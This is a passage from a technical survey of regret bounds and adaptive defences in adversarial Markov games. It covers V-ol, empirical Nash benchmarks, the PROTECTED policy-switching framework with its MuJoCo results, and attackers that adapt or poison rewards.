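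The lock would cause no regret against the worst-case value even if the rules forced the opponent to give rewards at these rates. The opponent could then draw a new random combination for every episode, so no policy could guarantee an expected reward above 1/2 + ε/2^H. A learner that picks every action at random gets exactly this expected reward against any combination.

A learner must discover the opponent's secret to have low ordinary regret, but the policy π* depends only on the rules of the game. A learner that knows the rules can calculate π* by working backwards from the last step and solving a small game at each state. If it plays π* from the first episode, it never has positive value regret, even if it learns nothing about its opponent.

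The task is harder for a learner that doesn't know the rules. Tian and colleagues point out that if the opponent's actions are hidden, the learner can't work out the rules from any amount of data, because it never knows which combination of actions produced a transition. Their algorithm, V-ol, doesn't estimate the rules.

### How V-ol works

V-ol stores three things for each state s at each step h: a value estimate V_h(s), a running loss for each action and a probability for each action. The value estimates start at H, the losses at 0, and the probabilities are equal. On the t-th visit to s at step h, the algorithm does the following:

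1. It draws an action from the probabilities, receives a reward r and moves to a state s′.
2. It updates the value estimate to (1 − α_t)·V_h(s) + α_t·(r + V_(h+1)(s′) + β_t). The bonus β_t shrinks like 1/√t.
3. It estimates the loss of the chosen action as (H − r − V_(h+1)(s′))/(p + η_t), where p is the probability with which it chose that action. All other actions get an estimate of 0. It averages these estimates into the running losses, again with weight α_t.
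4. It makes each action's new probability proportional to exp(−η_t × running loss/α_t).

The last two steps amount to running a version of EXP3 at every state. The small number η_t in the denominator stops the estimates from becoming extremely large when p is small. The algorithm uses a state's value estimate only at the previous step, to measure how good it is to arrive in that state, and not to choose the action there.

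These value estimates are optimistic, meaning that with high probability they never fall below the true worst-case values. The proof works backwards from the last step, assuming at each step h that the estimates for step h + 1 are high enough. EXP3 at state s does almost as well as any fixed set of action probabilities, including those of π*, which would secure the worst-case value of s against any opponent. The average of r + V_(h+1)(s′) therefore falls below that value by at most about EXP3's regret, and the bonus β_t covers this shortfall. The rest of the proof shows that the learner's actual reward stays close to its optimistic estimates, so it cannot fall far below V*.

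None of the four steps uses the opponent's action. Many other methods estimate a value for every combination of state, learner action and opponent action, so the learner must observe what the opponent did. V-ol treats the opponent's choice as part of a changing payoff, which EXP3 can already handle. Its regret bound therefore doesn't depend on the number of opponent actions, B. This matters most when there are several opponents, whom Tian and colleagues treat as one opponent choosing a joint action. Five opponents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. If the learner also has ten actions, a table of every combination needs a million entries for each state and step, whereas V-ol needs one value, ten losses and ten probabilities.

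### Why the rate is T^(2/3)

The weight α_t is (GH + 1)/(GH + t), where G ≥ 1 controls how quickly the algorithm forgets. With ten steps per episode, the 10,000th visit to a state counts for 0.1% of the new estimate if G = 1 and for 2% if G = 20. Bai and colleagues had used G = 1 in an earlier version for self-play. Against an arbitrary opponent, the regret bound is of order

√(G·H⁵·SAT) + HT/G + H²S,

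up to logarithms. With G = 1, the second term is linear in T. A larger G reduces it, but the estimates then rest on fewer observations and become noisier, which increases the first term. For T of at least H³SA, the best choice of G gives value regret of order

H²·(SA)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + H²S.

Suppose again that there are two states and two actions, and the learner wants an average regret of at most a tenth of the largest possible reward. Ignoring constants and logarithms, V-ol needs about 4 million episodes with ten steps each, or 32 million with twenty. Under the bound for competing with the best Markov policy in hindsight, a learner needs 2.8 million episodes with ten steps each, or 5.8 billion with twenty. The weaker benchmark therefore greatly reduces the number of episodes needed when episodes are longer, but not when they are short.

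### Faster rates

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, reach a √T rate, with regret of order H√(S³AT), but against a lower benchmark, the value of a game in which the opponent sees the learner's current action before responding. For example, in a game where the learner earns a point if two coins show the same side, random play guarantees half a point on average when both players choose at once, but no strategy guarantees anything when the opponent chooses second. Under this benchmark, a learner that loses every round therefore has zero regret. The guarantee does cover opponents that can react this quickly. The algorithm is not computationally efficient.

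*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher benchmark instead, the empirical Nash value. This is the minimax value of a game in which the opponent may use at each state only behaviour it showed there in some episode. It is at least V*. If the opponent never changes its policy, the empirical Nash value equals the reward of the best response, so the regret is ordinary regret. The paper's algorithm resembles V-ol but restarts the bandit method at each state from time to time. If the opponent changes policy L − 1 times, the regret is at most of order √(LT), ignoring other factors. It never exceeds order T^(2/3), and the algorithm doesn't need to know L.

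*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, shows why methods of this type do no better than T^(2/3) regret. Suppose a state causes no loss for 990,000 episodes and then a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. A running average for that state never rises above 0.01, so at the previous step the learner counts at most 100 points of loss over those last episodes, when the true figure is 10,000. Forgetting after W visits limits the regret from this delay to order W but, as with the restarts under slowly changing dynamics, adds regret of order T/√W for relearning. The two balance at W = T^(2/3). The paper proves that the restarting method with a fixed rate of forgetting has regret of order T^(2/3) in the worst case, even if the opponent changes its policy at most once.

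The new algorithm avoids this by keeping many tables that each predict a loss for every state. A table loses weight if its predictions are too low compared with the observed loss and its own prediction for the next step. The algorithm mixes the tables differently at each state, so that the local predictions stay close to the loss of the whole episode. With S states at each step, its regret against the empirical Nash value is of order H^(5/2)·S·√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for any opponent. In the ten-step example, this lowers the requirement from 4 million episodes to about 800,000. But the number of tables grows exponentially with the number of states, and for a million episodes the paper's upper bound on that number is about 10^140. Finding an efficient algorithm with the same rate remains an open problem.

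| Method | Benchmark | Growth with T | Efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-ol | Minimax value | T^(2/3) | Yes |
| Appel and Kosoy | Minimax value if the opponent moves second | √T | No |
| Restarting method | Empirical Nash value | √T to T^(2/3), depending on how much the opponent changes | Yes |
| Weighted tables | Empirical Nash value | √T | No |

### Opponents that reveal their policies

A learner could keep the stronger benchmark, the best policy in hindsight, if it received more information, but seeing the opponent's actions is not enough. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* proves this with an opponent that decides every second state and remembers the whole episode. This opponent can imitate any POMDP by producing the POMDP's observations one after another, so the learner gets no more information from seeing its actions than it would from those observations. Exponential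 regret is unavoidable even if the opponent follows the same policy in every episode.

In the paper on weighted tables, Liu and colleagues write that sublinear ordinary regret is well established when the learner sees the opponent's actions. That claim conflicts with this lower bound, and the earlier guarantees they cite for such games concern the minimax value.

The learner can do better if the opponent reveals its entire policy after each episode, including its choices for states that never occurred. The learner can then estimate what every policy in its benchmark set would have earned against that opponent. It still has to learn the rules of the game, so it adds a bonus to its estimates for rarely tried combinations of actions. It then updates a weight for each policy, as Hedge does. In the table, "with memory" means history-dependent, n is the number of different policies the opponent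 uses, and the upper bounds omit logarithms.

| What the learner sees | Benchmark | Opponent's policies | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Markov | One fixed policy with memory | At least order min(T, 2^H) |
| Actions | Markov | One of H Markov policies, at random in each episode | At least order min(T, 2^H)/H |
| Whole policy, afterwards | Markov | Any | At most order √(H⁴S²AB·T) |
| Whole policy, afterwards | With memory | n different policies | At most order √(H⁴S²AB·T) + √(n·H³SAB·T) + n·H√T |
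| Whole policy, afterwards | With memory | Any of 2^H Markov policies | At least order min(T, 2^H) |

The bound in the fourth row is sublinear as long as n grows more slowly than √T. In hindsight, the best policy with memory is always a best response to some mixture of the policies the opponent has used, so the learner can keep best responses to a fine grid of such mixtures instead of tracking every policy with memory.

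The game behind the last row has a single state, and the learner earns a point in each episode if its last action matches the opponent's. The opponent chooses every action by tossing a fair coin, so any learner earns about 500 points over 1,000 episodes of 21 steps. But the opponent's first 20 actions are almost always different from one episode to the next, so a policy that had memorised all 1,000 sequences could use them to recognise each episode and earn nearly 1,000 points. The learner's regret against that policy is about 500 points. This regret is a poor measure of the learner's quality, because the memorised list would be useless in the next episode.

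Computation remains an obstacle even when the opponent's policies are revealed. The paper proves that no efficient algorithm can achieve regret of poly(S, A, H) · T^(1−c) for any constant c > 0, unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm. Assuming that some NP problem has no such algorithm is weaker than assuming that noisy parity is hard. The result holds even if the learner knows the rules and the opponent picks at random from a small, known set of Markov policies.

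A real attacker is unlikely to reveal its policy. A defender that reconstructs an incident from logs sees what the attacker did, which corresponds to the first two rows. To get the information in the remaining rows, it would need something like a copy of the attacker's program.

### A floor for the defender

Suppose a defender chooses between two configurations of its system, and the attacker has a strong and a weak attack. The table gives the defender's reward per episode.

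| Configuration | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The minimax value is 0.4, and the hardened configuration guarantees it. If the attacker only uses the weak attack, the best response is the normal configuration, which earns 0.9. A defender that stays hardened has zero value regret but earns 0.5 less per episode than that response, which over 1,000 episodes means 400 points instead of 900.

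Meeting this benchmark guarantees the defender a minimum value but doesn't require it to adapt. A defender that plays any policy with zero exploitability meets the benchmark from the first episode and never has to change policy. The minimum can also be very low. The operator with the rewired lamps, for example, can guarantee only one success in 2^H episodes. V-ol can't guarantee even that, because it needs to observe the true state.

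An algorithm may still earn more than the benchmark. Tian and colleagues note that V-ol earns more than V* against an opponent so weak that π* would also earn more than V*. This doesn't guarantee any additional reward in the example, because the hardened configuration earns 0.4 against both attacks.

Two of the newer measures do require a defender to adapt to a consistently weak attacker. The empirical Nash value is 0.9 if the attacker never uses its strong attack. Appel and Kosoy show that a learner with low regret on every model in a class must come close to the highest worst-case value among the models that fit its environment. If one of those models allows only the weak attack, the target is again 0.9. But a single strong attack in a million episodes lowers both targets to 0.4 for the entire million, and a defender that never leaves the hardened configuration then has zero regret again.

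## Adapting among a small set of prepared policies

A defender that only has to choose between a hardened and a normal configuration can soon find out which works better. The lower bounds apply to a defender that competes with every possible policy. Liu and colleagues, who proved Proposition 4.3 for attacked observations, therefore have the defender train a few policies that suit different attacks before deployment, so that during deployment it only has to learn which of them to use. Their framework is called PROTECTED, short for "pre-training non-dominated policies towards online adaptation".

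### Five options instead of every policy

During deployment, the defender runs EXP3 with each prepared policy as one option and the total reward of each episode as feedback. The attack may distort the apparent dynamics, but EXP3 can still be used because each episode's total reward lies between 0 and H. The defender stores one number per policy and never retrains a network.

With N prepared policies, the average regret per episode against the best of them is at most

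2H·√(N ln N / T).

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 0.2H. Reducing it to 0.1H takes about 3,200 episodes, and reducing it to 0.01H takes about 320,000. A longer horizon increases the largest possible reward but not the number of policies.

This regret ignores all policies outside the set. Liu and colleagues measure what the defender loses by leaving them out with the gap,

Gap = max over ν of [max over all π of J(π, ν) − max over prepared π′ of J(π′, ν)],

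and prove that the average regret against all policies is at most

2H·√(N ln N / T) + Gap.

The proof treats the attacker's T choices as a single attacker that picks one of them at random at the start of each episode. The definition of the gap covers such attackers, so the best policy overall can beat the best prepared one by at most Gap per episode on average.

The first term is the regret from learning, which shrinks as T grows. The second doesn't shrink, so total regret can still grow linearly in T, and PROTECTED therefore doesn't contradict Proposition 4.3. It is designed to keep the slope of that linear growth small.

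Two more configurations added to the earlier example show how the terms trade off. The table gives the defender's reward per episode.

| Configuration | Strong attack | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Outdated | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Suppose the defender prepares only the hardened and normal configurations. Each is the best reply to one of the attacks, but the set can still lack a better reply to a mix of them. If the attacker uses the weak attack in 37.5% of episodes, both configurations earn 0.4 on average, while the balanced configuration would earn 0.48, about 0.08 more.

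Adding the balanced configuration reduces the gap to zero but gives EXP3 a third option to test. Over 100 episodes, adding it raises the bound on total regret from 32 points to 36, so a smaller set suits a short deployment. Over 1,000 episodes, it lowers the bound from 156 points to 115.

### Finding policies worth adding

The outdated configuration never belongs in the set. Choosing between hardened and normal by a coin toss earns 0.25 against the strong attack and 0.65 against the weak one, more than the outdated configuration earns against each. Liu and colleagues call a policy dominated if some random mixture of the prepared policies earns at least as much against every attacker. Neither hardened nor normal alone dominates the outdated configuration, so it counts as dominated only because the definition allows mixtures.

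To build the set, their algorithm repeatedly adds the policy with the largest gain, where

gain(π) = min over mixtures ω of max over ν of [J(π, ν) − J(ω, ν)].

A gain of 0.1 means that for every mixture of the prepared policies, there is an attack against which the new policy earns at least 0.1 more than the mixture.

In the example, the algorithm starts with the normal configuration, which has the highest reward in the table. The hardened configuration then has a gain of 0.3 and the balanced one 0.25, so the algorithm adds the hardened one. The balanced configuration now has a gain of 0.08, and the algorithm adds it next. After that, no configuration has a positive gain, and the algorithm stops with a gap of zero.

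For any δ > 0, Theorem 4.10 guarantees that the largest gain falls to δ or below after finitely many rounds, and that the gap is then at most δ. The proof divides the possible rewards against each deterministic attacker into intervals of width δ. There are only finitely many combinations of intervals, so eventually a new policy shares its combination with an old one. The rewards of these two policies differ by at most δ against every attacker, so the new policy's gain is at most δ.

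That argument gives little indication of how long the search takes. With two states, two possible displays for each state and ten steps, there are 2^20 deterministic attackers. If δ is a tenth of the largest reward, the number of combinations has about a million digits.

The theorem's second part is more useful. If the smallest set of policies with a gap of zero has k members, and each round has a unique best policy to add, the algorithm reaches a gap of zero within k + 1 rounds. Taken literally, the uniqueness condition fails in any episode with more than one step, because two policies may differ only in situations that their own earlier actions rule out, and such policies earn the same against every attacker. The condition makes sense if such policies count as one.

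For neural networks, the search is much less exact. Liu and colleagues swap the order of the inner minimum and maximum, so that the algorithm fixes an attacker before choosing the mixture. The best mixture is then simply the prepared policy that does best against that attacker. Training repeats three steps:

1. Find the prepared policy that earns most against the current attacker.
2. Adjust the attacker to increase the new policy's lead over that prepared policy.
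3. Adjust the new policy to earn more against the attacker.

The attacker looks for attacks that the existing set of policies handles badly and a new policy could handle well. In worst-case training, it would instead try to minimise the defender's reward.

In theory, the swap changes nothing as long as the attacker can choose randomly among attacks at the start of each episode. If it can't, the search can miss useful policies. The balanced configuration is never the best reply to either attack alone, so an attacker network that always carried out the same attack would not lead the algorithm to add it.

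Gradient training may also get stuck before it finds the policy with the largest gain. In that case, the measured gain can be small even when the gap is large, and Theorem 4.10 guarantees nothing about the finished set.

### When a small set is not enough

Theorem 4.11 gives a case in which a set of policies can have a small gap only if its size is exponential in the number of steps, H. At each step the true state is one of two, chosen by a fair coin, and the defender earns a point if its action matches the state. The attacker decides for each step whether to show the true state or the other one, which gives 2^H patterns. For each pattern, a policy that trusts the display at the steps where it is true and reverses it at the others earns all H points. Liu and colleagues prove that any set with fewer than 2^H policies has a gap of at least 1/4.

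With 20 steps, a gap of 1/4 is only just over 1% of the possible reward, so the theorem alone doesn't show that small sets perform badly. A simpler argument raises the gap to 1/2. If two patterns differ at some step, a policy's expected losses at that step under the two patterns add up to 1. Every policy therefore loses at least half a point in total against at least one of them, so keeping the loss below half a point for every pattern takes 2^H policies.

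The gap is far larger for small sets. If the attacker tosses a coin at every step to choose its pattern, each policy earns H/2 on average. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average. It implies that at least one pattern keeps all N policies below or close to H/2 + √(H ln N / 2), and therefore

Gap ≥ H/2 − √(H ln N / 2).

With five policies and 20 steps, the gap is at least 6 points out of 20. Over 1,000 steps, it is at least 471 out of 1,000, so in this problem the best of five policies can do little better than guessing. Reducing the gap to a tenth of the number of steps would take more than 600 policies for 20 steps and more than 70 trillion for 100.

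But this problem is only hard for a defender that chooses among complete policies. As noted earlier, seeing the reward at each step reveals the whole pattern after one episode. The defender can even cope with a pattern that changes in every episode. It runs a separate copy of Hedge for each step, with four options: trust the display, reverse it, always take the first action or always take the second. The reward reveals the true state and therefore what all four would have earned. Hedge's bound gives

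regret ≤ H·√(2T ln 4)

against every policy that uses only the current display. With 20 steps, the average regret falls below a tenth of H after about 280 episodes. EXP3 over 2^20 complete policies needs 5.8 billion for the same guarantee. The step-by-step method works because every action has an immediate reward and doesn't affect later states. In the earlier example of the operator and the lamps, neither condition holds.

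Liu and colleagues also prove that there is always a finite set with a gap of zero, namely the set of all deterministic policies. They give its size as order (SA)^H, but that appears to be the number of histories a policy may have to respond to. With two states, two actions and ten steps, there are about 700,000 histories of displays and actions, and a deterministic policy chooses one of two actions for each. Counting policies that always behave alike as one still leaves 2^2046 policies. The proposition still holds, because it requires only that the set be finite. EXP3 over the whole set would need more than 10^600 episodes before its bound became informative.

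### Tests on simulated robots

Liu and colleagues tested PROTECTED on four robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They prepared five policies for each robot and compared PROTECTED with three methods that each train a single policy. ATLA-PPO trains the defender and an attacker in turn, PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with a stronger attacker, and WocaR-PPO estimates the worst-case reward without training an attacker.

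The defences faced random false readings, a heuristic attack and two learned attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD. In SA-RL, a network chooses the false state directly, which becomes difficult when the state has many components. PA-AD learns which direction to push the defender's action, then searches for a false state that pushes it that way. For each learned attack, the paper reports the most damaging of 108 trained attackers.

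The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with PROTECTED first and the best of the three other methods second.

| Robot | No attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,652 and 3,616 | 2,526 and 2,390 | 2,896 and 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 6,319 and 4,178 | 6,085 and 3,770 | 5,803 and 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,095 and 6,289 | 5,089 and 5,365 | 4,411 and 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,769 and 5,596 | 4,524 and 3,822 | 4,312 and 3,164 |

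PROTECTED has the highest average in 19 of the paper's 20 comparisons. The exception is HalfCheetah under SA-RL, where WocaR-PPO's average is 276 points higher. Many of PROTECTED's leads are small compared with the variation between episodes. Under PA-AD, for example, it leads by 317 points on Hopper and 142 on HalfCheetah, but both standard deviations are more than 700.

The size of the largest lead is somewhat uncertain because an appendix gives PROTECTED's median on Walker2d under PA-AD as 4,239 instead of 5,803. The lower figure and its standard deviation are identical to WocaR-PPO's best result in the same table, and the Ant row has a similar match, so these are probably copying errors. Even with the lower figure, PROTECTED would lead by about 1,500 points.

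The benefit also doesn't come entirely from adaptation. Each reported score is the median of 21 training runs, but among the best runs, WocaR-PPO beats PROTECTED under PA-AD on Hopper (3,284 against 3,057) and narrowly on HalfCheetah. Liu and colleagues suggest that the other methods often get stuck in poor solutions, while their own avoids this by looking for policies that behave differently. Li and colleagues gave a similar explanation and developed BARPO, which trains a single policy but adjusts the attacker's strength to make poor solutions easier to avoid. They report that it consistently outperforms ordinary worst-case training.

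In another experiment, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of switching from the effect of the choice of policies by putting the three competing policies into one set and letting EXP3 choose among them. Under PA-AD, this raised the reward over the best single policy by only 1% to 3% on three robots and by 16% on Walker2d. Switching helps little if the available policies have similar weaknesses.

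Rewards rose as the set grew from three policies to five and then seven, and three were enough to beat the other methods under PA-AD. But EXP3's bound on average regret also rises with the size of the set. After 800 episodes, it is 0.13H for three policies and 0.26H for seven. Training takes about twice as long as it does with earlier methods.

### How much adaptation is needed

In tests by Liu and colleagues, the defence found its best policy within 800 episodes. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* tests the defence with less time. The table shows rewards under PA-AD. The last column is for the paper's own method, A3B, which uses a single policy and doesn't adapt between episodes.

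| Robot | PROTECTED, no adaptation | PROTECTED, 10 episodes | PROTECTED, full adaptation | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,210 | 3,221 | 2,896 | 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 4,480 | 5,520 | 5,803 | 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,331 | 4,522 | 4,411 | 4,478 |
| Ant | 3,103 | 4,186 | 4,312 | 3,205 |

Ten episodes gave most of the benefit, although EXP3's regret bound after ten episodes exceeds the largest possible reward. Adaptation took longer when there was no attack: HalfCheetah's reward was 4,777 without adaptation, 5,722 after ten episodes and 7,095 with full adaptation. The results for full adaptation match those of Liu and colleagues, so they are not an independent replication. In some other comparisons, Hopper and HalfCheetah scores were higher after ten episodes than after full adaptation, which suggests that differences of a few hundred points may be noise.

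A3B beats PROTECTED on all four robots if PROTECTED cannot adapt, but loses on all four once PROTECTED has had ten episodes to adapt. A3B considers which nearby true states the attacker might have wanted to disguise as the displayed one. It gives little weight to a state in which the attacker could have changed the defender's action much more by showing a different false reading. In training, A3B uses these estimates to penalise actions that would be much worse in the likely true states.

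A3B also lost less reward under attacks outside the permitted radius. When the radius of a simpler attack doubled from 0.15 to 0.3 on HalfCheetah, A3B's reward fell from 4,986 to 3,896, while that of PROTECTED with ten episodes of adaptation fell from 4,551 to 2,410. EXP3 can only choose among prepared policies, so it can't help much if none of them suits the attack.

PA-AD may no longer be a strong enough test. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a newer attack defeats several defences that partly withstand PA-AD, though these are fixed defences rather than adaptive sets of policies.

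Some attacks leave even a perfectly adapted policy unable to complete its task, so training against the strongest available attack isn't a remedy. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore adjusts the attack at each state so that a chosen fraction of the reward at stake remains achievable. If a policy could earn 100 points without an attack and 20 under the worst one, 80 points are at stake, and preserving half of them would keep a total of 60 achievable.

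### Attacks that change during deployment

Liu and colleagues also tested attackers that switch PA-AD on and off against the Ant robot. Some switched at regular intervals of 100 to 1,000 episodes, while others had a 20% to 80% chance of switching every 50 episodes. PROTECTED's average reward stayed above that of two competing methods, and its weights shifted as the attack changed. However, PROTECTED, once adapted, already beats both methods with and without PA-AD, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well it follows the switches. Comparing it with the best single policy from its own set would have been more informative.

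EXP3 doesn't guarantee that the defender will follow such changes. Suppose it chooses between the hardened and normal configurations, and the attacker uses the weak attack for 1,000 episodes before changing to the strong one. By then the normal configuration is 500 points ahead in EXP3's running totals. The hardened one gains 0.3 points per episode on it, so it needs another 1,667 episodes to catch up. At that point either configuration would have earned about 1,067 points if used throughout. A defender that always used the normal one therefore has almost no regret, although switching to the hardened one when the attack changed would have earned 500 points more.

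A defender that forgets old results, as the restarting methods do, reacts faster. If it reduced the weight of past results by 1% per episode, the hardened configuration would take the lead after about 98 episodes instead of 1,667.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, use forgetting to protect drones whose sensors are under attack. They prepare policies by letting an adversary control part of each action during training. With a 20% share, for example, the adversary determines 20% of the drone's movement and the policy determines the other 80%. Different shares produce different policies, and the set also includes one trained in the standard way.

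During deployment, the drone chooses among its policies with discounted Thompson sampling, which estimates each policy's chance of success and gives recent results more weight. For each choice, it draws a plausible value from every estimate and uses the policy with the highest draw, so it still occasionally tries policies whose success rates are uncertain. In simulations with moving obstacles and falsified sensor data, this method found shorter routes and avoided conflicts more often than fixed robust policies.

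Panda and Guo also present a regret analysis and conclude that the method eventually selects the best robust policy under changing, previously unseen attacks. This can't hold for every changing attack. If a coin toss decides each time which policy will do best, past results don't help predict the next one, so the guarantee needs some limit on how the attack changes. It also covers only the best policy in the set, and a better one may exist outside it.

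### Attackers that know the defence

An attacker that knows how the defender adapts can plan for it. Liu and colleagues consider one that knows the prepared policies and expects the defender to find the best of them. It chooses

min over ν of [max over prepared π of J(π, ν)],

which is the attack that leaves even the best prepared policy with as little as possible. This is the right calculation for an attacker that must use one rule for the entire deployment. An attacker that can change its rule has more options, because it can also exploit the learning process.

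A predictable learner is especially easy to exploit. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) studies a defender that always chooses the best plan for the attack frequencies it has seen so far. An attacker can repeat a seven-round sequence that makes this defender choose the wrong plan in five of every seven rounds. The defender's regret is then at least 1.5 per cycle, or at least 1,500 after 7,000 rounds.

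PROTECTED avoids this problem by drawing its policy at random. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) explains that a deterministic learner cannot achieve sublinear regret against an adversary that reacts to the learner's earlier choices. The paper therefore uses the randomised method Exp3-IX, a version of EXP3 that, like V-ol, adds a small number to the denominator of each loss estimate.

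Randomisation keeps ordinary regret low but not policy regret, because an attacker with a long memory can respond permanently to a single choice by the defender. For example, it might use the weak attack until it first meets the hardened configuration, and the strong attack from then on. EXP3 starts with equal weights, so it will almost certainly try the hardened configuration within a few episodes. After that it can earn at most 0.4 per episode, whereas a defender that had always used the normal configuration would have kept earning 0.9.

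If the attacker remembers only the previous episode, the defender can still bound its policy regret by using each chosen policy for a block of episodes, as in the method of Arora and colleagues. For five policies, the bound on average policy regret falls to 0.2H after about 28,000 episodes, compared with 800 for ordinary regret.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* includes attackers that probe and adapt to cyber defences among its motivating examples. Its algorithm also uses blocks, and the paper proves that the algorithm needs the test that ends a block early.

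All these methods also assume that the defender receives its true reward. If the attacker can falsify the reward as well, it can make a bad policy look good, and EXP3 will learn to prefer that policy. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a transformer to choose good actions based on recent results, even when some rewards are false. The attackers learn alongside it over 20 rounds of training. In tests on problems without states, the version trained against adaptive attackers did better against adaptive attackers than the version trained against non-adaptive ones, but slightly worse against non-adaptive attackers.
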